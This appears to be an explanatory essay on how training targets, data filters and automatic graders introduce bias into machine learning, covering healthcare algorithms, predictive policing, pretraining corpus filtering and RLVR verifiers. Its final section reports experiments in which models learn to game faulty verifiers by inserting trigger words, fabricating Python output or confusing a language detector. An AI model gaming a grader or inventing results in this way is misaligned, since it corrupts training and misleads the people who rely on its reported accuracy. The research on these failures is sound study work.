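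The bills may have been completely accurate. In the earlier equation, nearly all the error was in the proxy gap, so predicting spending more accurately would not have reduced it. Comparing average scores wouldn't have revealed the error either, because Black patients scored slightly higher than White patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. But they were so much sicker that they should have scored even higher.

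To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulation used illness recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

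### Changing only the target

To test the target more fairly, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only what each had to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
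| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only moderately in how well they found expensive or sick patients, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled. More than half of that increase came from switching the training target from total costs to avoidable costs, which are in the same billing records. The developers could therefore have avoided much of the bias without collecting any new data.

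The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the target, to an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

Doctors had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

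A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect target. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the count also understates their needs, though by less than spending does.

### A radiologist's grade and a patient's pain

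Human experts can supply a poor target too. Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for damage. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grading scale might miss some of the damage, since researchers developed it decades ago in white British patients.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations by changing the target. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper, calls their study unusual because it aimed to remedy a disparity, while earlier work had mostly used machine learning to detect disparities. The researchers trained a neural network on about 25,000 knee X-rays, using the patient's own report of pain as the correct answer instead of the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

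On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than that of other patients. The gap shrank by 9%, to 9.7 points, among knees with the same radiologist's grade, and by 43%, to 6.1 points, among knees with the same score from the network. Much of the pain that the grade doesn't explain therefore seems to have a physical cause visible on an X-ray.

The network's results also depended on whose X-rays it was trained on. It accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did when trained on a diverse set, but only 2.3 times as much when trained on a set of the same size with no Black patients.

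The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it uses. It might also have detected signs of a patient's race in the image, which would make it look better at explaining a racial gap. It predicted pain even among patients of the same race, which shows that it learned something about knees, but signs of race could still account for part of the 43%.

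Neither study suggests that machine-made records are inherently better or worse. The poor target came from hospital billing systems in the first study and from medical specialists in the second. Both replacements relied on human judgement, with doctors' diagnoses used in the first study and patients' descriptions of their own pain in the second. Patients' reports are about as subjective as a training signal can be, but they were closer to what the researchers wanted to know.

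### What the time of a blood test reveals

A laboratory result depends on someone's decision to order the test, even though a machine counts the cells and the result seems much closer to the body than a bill is. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much information that decision contains. They tried to predict three-year survival using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006.

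The researchers first looked only at whether a doctor had ordered each of 272 kinds of test, not at the results. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, the order alone was associated with survival for 233 of the tests. Ordering a test was usually associated with a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups, it was associated with a lower risk.

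They then picked one occasion at random for each patient and test, and compared two sets of predictors of survival. The first was the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as abnormal, and the second was the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests compared.

White blood cell counts show that the timing of a test can reflect how sick a patient is. Among patients whose count was normal at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 p.m., at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. An abnormal count is a worse sign than a normal one, but the patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly very sick. Only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after their last test, because a doctor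 who repeats a test that soon is usually worried.

The hospital's log contains doctors' opinions about who is in danger, although no one asked for them. Agniel and colleagues think this information can improve predictions if researchers model it explicitly. That is reasonable when a hospital wants a forecast and its routines stay the same. It is riskier when the purpose is to help doctors notice what they have missed, because a model that learns from their worry will tend to rate a patient as safe when no one is worried. The model may also fail if the hospital changes its schedule. If all patients had to have blood tests at 4 a.m., the hour of a test would no longer show whether a doctor was worried.

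The comparison used one test at a time from two hospitals about twenty years ago, so it doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of modern results. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) also found that sicker patients had test results on more days. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, those in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

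Staff decisions about when to test patients can also create patterns that look biological. Researchers at first attributed an apparent daily rhythm in intensive care patients' blood sugar records to the body clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work found that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. Some developers now check for such effects. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists doctors' suspicions as a source of bias in its data and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

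Doctors' decisions about whom to test can also create a difference between groups in the records, even if the test is perfect. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have a disease. Doctors order the test for 80 of the sick people in group A but only 50 of those in group B. A model trained on these records that treats everyone without a positive test as healthy will learn that the disease affects 8% of group A and 5% of group B, when it affects 10% of both.

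### Two districts and one officer

In policing, a model trained on people's past decisions can also determine what enters the record next. During the 2010s, some American police departments began to plan patrols with software that predicted where crime would occur. In PredPol, a well-known program, each recorded incident temporarily raised the predicted crime rate in the same area, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Residents report some incidents, and officers discover others on patrol, but only in the places they visit.

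*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier simulation of this problem by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rate of drug crime.

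Ensign and colleagues explain this with an urn model. One officer covers districts A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The officer will visit A on about 60% of days, so about 60% of the new balls will be red. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has a mean of 0.60 and a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.69. The correct share is 0.50, but collecting more data does not, on average, move the urn closer to it.

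Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is the current share of red balls, the expected share among new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This is smaller than x whenever the urn contains both colours. When half the balls are red, 47.6% of new balls will be red, which matches A's true share of crime. The urn does not settle at that share, because once it reaches 47.6%, the officer visits A less often and only 45.2% of new balls are red. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the officer goes only to B. The record does not reveal this problem, because fewer visits to A produce fewer recorded crimes there, which makes the fewer visits appear justified.

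The limit can take a very long time to reach, though. If we ignore luck, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour falls to 40% red after about 1,400 recorded crimes, but reaches 10% only after about 350 billion. The shift is faster when the districts differ more, and when the program discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data from two Oakland districts, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days, the simulated patrols converged on the district with more crime, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' combined crime.

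Residents' reports reduce the problem because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. Suppose that reports and discoveries count equally, and that residents report crime at the true rates. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the share of red balls then settles where

x = (0.05x + 0.05) / [(0.05x + 0.05) + (0.055(1 − x) + 0.055)]

The solution is 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. For the two Oakland districts, the same calculation assigns 59.9% of patrols to the busier one instead of 56.7%. Feedback is therefore a much smaller risk for a department that relies largely on residents' calls than for one that relies on what its officers find. But this assumes that residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police.

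### Discarding records to correct the feedback

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards more of the discoveries from the places that police visit most. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a ball for that crime only if the second ball is the other colour. If 90% of the balls are red, the colour for A, this discards 90% of discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

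Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, and the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, finding a crime on 10% of visits in each. The raw record contains 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the correction, about 9 remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates. A department could get the same result by keeping every record and, as Moya and colleagues did with their audits, giving more weight to those that had a smaller chance of selection. Neither method helps with a district that officers never visit.

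The correction changes only the program's input data, so a department could use it without knowing how the program works. When the researchers applied it to PredPol in a simulation with the Oakland data, the predictions were still noisy but varied around the correct shares.

The correction accounts for where officers go, but not for differences in how they record offences once there. If officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those in B, the corrected urn will settle at two thirds red even when crime is equally common in both. The evidence from speeding fines in Florida suggests that officers do not always treat the same offence equally. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how feedback can arise but not how often it has distorted real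 police patrols.

### How data scientists settle on a target

These studies examined finished or simulated systems. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education how they had chosen targets in their own projects. "Bricolage" means making something from whatever is available, and the interviews suggest that data scientists usually choose targets this way. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the construct first and then collecting suitable data, but these data scientists mostly started with the data they had and looked for a target in it.

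They wanted the target to be valid, but also easy to predict, simple, cheap and usable in other places. Several set a firm minimum for accuracy. One would continue with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. They were more flexible about validity, which no single number measures, and accepted flaws when the stakes seemed low. This favors targets that are easy to predict, whether or not they are valid, so the spending algorithm would have done well by such a standard.

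One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. The new model was more accurate, but partly because its inputs and target were nearly the same. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

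Another participant had combined several measures to estimate how engaged students were with a learning product. Colleagues believed a new feature had helped, and they distrusted the model when its estimates didn't support this. The participant thought the combined measure was more valid, but found it easier to defend a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data". Here, the appearance of objectivity influenced which target the company used.

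Some participants looked closely for errors. One worked with vets to define animal diseases from clinical records, and together they revised each definition 20 to 30 times after examining the animals it had misclassified. Another abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The accuracy figures didn't show this problem, and the participant found it by asking how patients had come to be in the data.

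The study interviewed only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so it can't show how common these practices are. Participants may also have described their work as more careful than it was. Still, someone found the most serious flaw described in the interviews because they knew the clinic, whereas participants made most of their other changes in response to problems they could see in the data or the results.

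### Testing for the wrong target

The usual accuracy checks compare a model's predictions with its training target, so they can't show whether the target itself is wrong. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test that uses other outcomes as well. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the construct and one thing the model shouldn't predict, such as race. The model passes if there is strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable proxies better than it predicts the thing it shouldn't.

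To make the comparison, the analyst uses data set aside for the purpose to convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, then calculates how wrong each probability was for each person. A common measure is log loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The analyst then ranks each person's losses and tests whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest loss.

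Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The model's predictions had an AUC of 0.63 for those grades, but 0.89 for whether a student was White. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. A second version, trained to remove information about race, also failed.

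The second failure is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the students in these data were White. Even a score that contained no information about race would give every student a 93% probability of being White, for an average log loss of about 0.25. Half the students had above-median grades, so a model predicting that outcome would need to be right for about 93% of all students, with matching confidence, to reach the same loss. Coston converts the score separately for each outcome to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but this doesn't remove the advantage of an outcome that is nearly always the same. The AUC doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so the first model's 0.89 is still a reason for concern.

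The COMPAS risk score also failed the test, because Coston could not establish that it predicted a new arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The comparison with race narrowly failed too, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cutoff of 0.025. Coston treats any failure as inconclusive, because the cause may be too little data. A pass is also limited evidence, because a model could predict arrests much better than race even if arrests were a poor measure of crime.

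The test also requires the analyst to suspect the right problem beforehand. The hospital algorithm's average scores were almost the same for Black and White patients, so an analyst who looked for race in them would have found little. To find the problem, the analyst would have had to name spending as the forbidden outcome and illness as the acceptable one.

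## Automatic gathering and filtering of web text and images

Language models learn by predicting the next word, so their developers choose text rather than a training target. For pretraining, the long first stage of training, they gather far more web pages than anyone could read and use software to discard most of them. No labeller judges the pages, so much of the risk of bias comes from how the pages are selected.

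### From a crawl to a dataset

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), one of the best-documented pretraining datasets, from web pages collected in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated C4 with different amounts of filtering to find out what the filters removed.

The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web. American servers hosted about 51% of the pages in a sample of the finished C4. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, 34 were hosted in India and fewer than one in Nigeria, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Websites often use servers abroad, so these figures probably understate how much Indian and Nigerian writing C4 contains.

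The C4 team kept a page only if a language detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was in English, which left 1.1 billion pages. The team then treated ordinary prose as the model of good text, dropping lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules and the removal of repeated text cut the dataset to 395 million pages. With duplicates removed, a press release copied to a thousand sites counts once, but developers have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. None of the audits described here measured whether that choice affects some groups more than others.

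*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested similar filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. DeepMind's rules about the form of a page, written for its Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but only 19% from law sites. Many of the fashion pages consisted of product names and had probably relied on pictures. Discarding the pages that scored lowest on the language detector CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed another English detector. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others contained many foreign names. Differences in topic and length didn't fully explain the low scores of Asian pages.

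### What a list of forbidden words removed

The C4 team also deleted every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled this blocklist to stop a search box from suggesting such words. A word that would be embarrassing as a search suggestion may be appropriate in a medical article, but the C4 rule removed pages regardless of context. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how OSCAR, a multilingual dataset, also relies on a borrowed list to identify adult pages. Schools normally use this list, which has about 3.7 million entries, to control internet access, and Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week.

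The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of their text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 words, compared with 430 for those that stayed, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a forbidden word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of deleted pages about gay people, and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist therefore removed much of what the team wanted removed, but also a considerable amount of harmless text.

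A program estimated each page's dialect of English from patterns in tweets and American census data. The blocklist deleted 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found a similar figure of 37% for African American English, but also showed that the dialect program was unreliable. Three native speakers looked for features of the dialect, such as "He be driving" for something a person does regularly, in texts that the program had labelled. They found such features in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers still found the dialect more often in the deleted texts than in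 those that remained, so the blocklist was not necessarily fairer than it seemed. But the 42% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of African American writing that C4 lost.

### What a quality classifier learns to favour

Other developers use a quality classifier, a program that learns to distinguish "good" text from random web pages. OpenAI's examples of good text for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit users therefore helped define quality without knowing it, and in 2016 about 71% of them were men.

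OpenAI described this classifier but did not release it, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the other factors. Each effect was modest. For example, schools in areas with house prices twice as high scored one percentage point higher on average.

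The effects can add up, though. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000. Another school of the same size is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20% have degrees and a house costs $100,000. The researchers' equation puts the difference between their scores at

0.069 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.4 + 0.010 × log₂(8) ≈ 0.12

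or 12 percentage points. The full equation explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers will outscore urban ones.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the score measured good writing, which might have justified a gap like this. News sites with poor records for accuracy scored about as well as reliable ones. In English exam essays, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. In Messick's terms, the classifier was measuring things outside the construct, mainly topic and genre.

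Lucy and colleagues tested this more directly by training four classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text. If a classifier ignored topic, about 10% of the pages on each topic would rank in its top tenth and about 10% in its bottom tenth.

| Examples of good text | Used for | Topic with the largest share in the top tenth | Topic with the largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
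| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | GPT-3 | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages linked on Reddit | The Pile, an open dataset | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Meta's LLaMA | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia alone | Part of the mixture for Google's PaLM | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |

Some results don't fit a simple explanation based on power. Pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organisations, and a country's economic output had no significant relationship with its scores.

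### Matching pictures to captions

Developers of image models need pictures with accurate captions. They usually take the caption from alt text, the description that a website supplies for people who can't see the picture. Many descriptions are useless, so developers check them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture into a list of numbers u and a caption into another list v. The filter calculates their similarity,

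s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and discards the pair if s is too low. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million English captions and their pictures, which it has not released, so those unseen pairs are the example of a good match. The makers of DataComp, an open dataset, kept the top 30% of pairs because this gave good results on tests such as naming the object in a photograph.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. English captions passed 48% of the time, and pairs from Western web domains generally passed more often than others. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those that mentioned other identities.

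The researchers also ran face-recognition software on a sample and examined about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 142 pictures labelled male for every 100 labelled female before filtering, and 164 afterwards. The results for race were less expected, as pictures that a second method classed as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those classed as White, Latino and Black.

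Both methods guess people's identities and make mistakes. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions. The sites with the highest pass rates were mostly online shops and stock-photo sellers, which have a commercial reason to describe pictures accurately. If caption quality explains a gap in pass rates between groups, CLIP may be working as intended, but the finished dataset will still contain fewer pictures of the group with worse captions.

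### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Many newer text filters use a language model's ratings. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, developers at Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 to rate the educational value of sample pages, then trained a classifier to imitate its ratings. What counts as good text now depends on the instruction the developers write and on what the rating model learned from its own training data.

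Deas and colleagues compared how 16 filters scored web pages labelled as African American English or White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower average scores, and two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Six of the 16 filters relied on a language model's ratings, counting the four criteria of a system called QuRating separately. At least five of these six must therefore have favoured White Mainstream English.

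This suggests that the pattern persists, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. The researchers chose pages to which the dialect program gave a probability of at least 80%. In C4, native speakers had found the dialect least often in that range. If many of these pages were also lists of rappers' names, a good filter should reject them. In a second test, the researchers used recorded conversations between African Americans, and 11 of the 16 filters scored these above both tweets and song lyrics. The researchers didn't include conversations between White speakers, which would have been a fairer comparison.

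The same problem affects the comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed the educational filter. The program labelled about 0.03% of pages in FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Some of the pages filtered out were probably junk, and some were informal writing that nobody would call educational.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four filters for offensive text, including the Shutterstock blocklist, on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men.

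These figures are shares of the flagged sentences, not removal rates, so they could differ even if the blocklist treated both groups equally. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag 15 more about group A and 50 more about group B. The blocklist then accounts for 50 of the 65 flagged sentences about A, or 77%, but only half of the 100 about B. To judge the blocklist, we would need to know what share of all sentences about each group it flags. The slur list in the same study flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people.

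Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary web text could be much lower.

### The case for filtering by machine

Having people read every page isn't realistic. At one minute per page, about 9,000 people would have to work full-time for a year to read the 1.1 billion English pages used to make C4. Human editors would also have preferences, as the choice of Wikipedia and Reddit shows.

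Filters also improve measured performance. According to Hong and colleagues, models trained on CLIP-filtered data were among the best of their time at classifying images. But more filtering isn't always better. Lucy and colleagues cite an experiment by Leo Gao in which discarding too much text with a quality classifier made a language model worse at some tasks.

A model's average score can also rise while its accuracy on one dialect falls. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and 1% of the questions are in a dialect that a new filter removes from its training data. If accuracy falls to 60% on those questions and rises to 81% on the rest, the overall score rises to 80.8%. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests probably contain very little African American English, so developers who choose filters by test score may not notice such a drop.

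The best argument for automatic filters is that other people can rerun them, which they can't do with an editor's judgment. Because C4's makers had published their filtering rules, Dodge and colleagues could identify the pages that the filters had removed. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) recommends measuring a dataset's composition while building it. A developer could use the same approach to compare a filter's pass rates for different dialects or countries before training starts.

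But this advantage depends on developers releasing their filters or describing them in detail. The makers of open datasets such as C4 and FineWeb do this, but commercial developers often don't. Lucy and colleagues found that documentation for prominent commercial models was often not detailed enough for this kind of audit, and in 2025 Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3. The best-known audit of GPT-3's filter tested a reconstruction of the filter, and outsiders can't check how closely it matches the original.

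A published filter's exclusions can also be hard to explain. OpenAI released CLIP without its training data, so Hong and colleagues could measure which pictures it excluded but could not trace those exclusions to the examples it was trained on.

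## Training experiments with automatic graders

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier marks a language model's answers. Researchers can deliberately put a fault into the verifier, train one model with the fault and another without it, and measure the fault's effect. Audits of existing records don't allow this kind of experiment.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

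Suppose a model has to work out 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637. The training program has the model write several answers, say four, and the verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If only the first is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

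A widely used version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r is an answer's reward and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly the program encourages or discourages it. The four advantages in the example are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a positive one makes the model more likely to repeat everything in it, including the opening words and the layout. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

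Now suppose the verifier wrongly accepts the second answer too. The mean rises to 0.5, and both accepted answers get an advantage of 1. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one, and reinforces the correct one less than before.

Researchers often call rewards from automatic graders objective. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes exact-answer checks in mathematics and test results in code as "objective, task-grounded signals". The description is fair in one sense, because no rater's mood or prejudice affects the verdict. But somebody chose the reference answer, the formats that count as a match, and which tests to write.

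People choose an automatic grader's reference answers and decide what counts as correct, and they can get either wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, were faulty, and that 62% of a sample of database questions had annotation errors. If the aim is sound reasoning, a grader that checks only the final number will reward a lucky guess. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not express the intended problem.

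### Which correct answers a verifier rejects

A typical mathematics verifier finds the final answer in the model's text, tidies it and compares it with the reference answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four such programs by rewriting 4,990 known answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of these was therefore a mistake, so nobody had to judge individual cases. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers.

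The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Xin scored each program only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the inputs differed slightly. But two of the programs were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of answers. With the library's default setting, 93% of the wrongful rejections involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation. An earlier explanation was that mathematical notation is difficult to read.

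Another of the programs wrongly rejected none of the answers it judged, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of those it was given. It also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none below that, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly 1 at 10,000. It accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but the threshold can't be inferred from that rate.

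Models don't produce these rewritten answers at the rates Xin did, so the audit doesn't measure how often a verifier rejects correct answers in training. Gupta and Joshi cite studies of real model outputs. In one, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and the usual causes were differences in language, format or notation. Rule-based verifiers rarely accepted wrong answers. They accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase an answer.

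Because these errors are systematic, a model that habitually uses an unusual notation will lose marks every time, however good its mathematics.

### Tests that reject working code

The best-documented faults in tests of code are in SWE-bench Verified. Developers use this benchmark to evaluate models rather than train them, but tests of the same kind serve as rewards in training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each, a model gets a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and tests determine whether the fix works. Although three software developers had checked every problem, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% contained errors. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

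OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 are all sound, and the true figure is probably higher.

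In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is named in the original programmer's repair but not in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug, while the tests come from a repair that fixed three.

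Tests also accept code that people would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others were badly written, which the tests weren't designed to detect. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

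The maintainers were also an imperfect reference. They accepted only 68% of human-written repairs that the projects had adopted years earlier, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The tests would have given the same result each time, so automation here removes much of the noise in human review, but it also leaves out part of what the reviewers care about.

METR found little sign of the fault that OpenAI reported. When its maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more bad tests, and METR's sample was very small.

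### Faults planted in a verifier

Audits like these count errors but don't show what a model learns from them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect verifier for sums like the one above and added one fault at a time. They used each version to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, then tested the models on 500 new sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the faults.

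| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
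| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training with random rejections ended, so "delay" understates the effect.

Systematic rejections did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can avoid rejection this way only when it controls the trigger. If a verifier rejected every answer to questions on a certain subject, the model could learn nothing from those questions.

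Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was far worse. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and then did the sum, usually correctly. The verifier soon accepted nearly every answer, so the advantages fell to zero and the models stopped improving while their performance was still mediocre. When the trigger word was "python", the models wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. In one example, they gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier rewarded these answers, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

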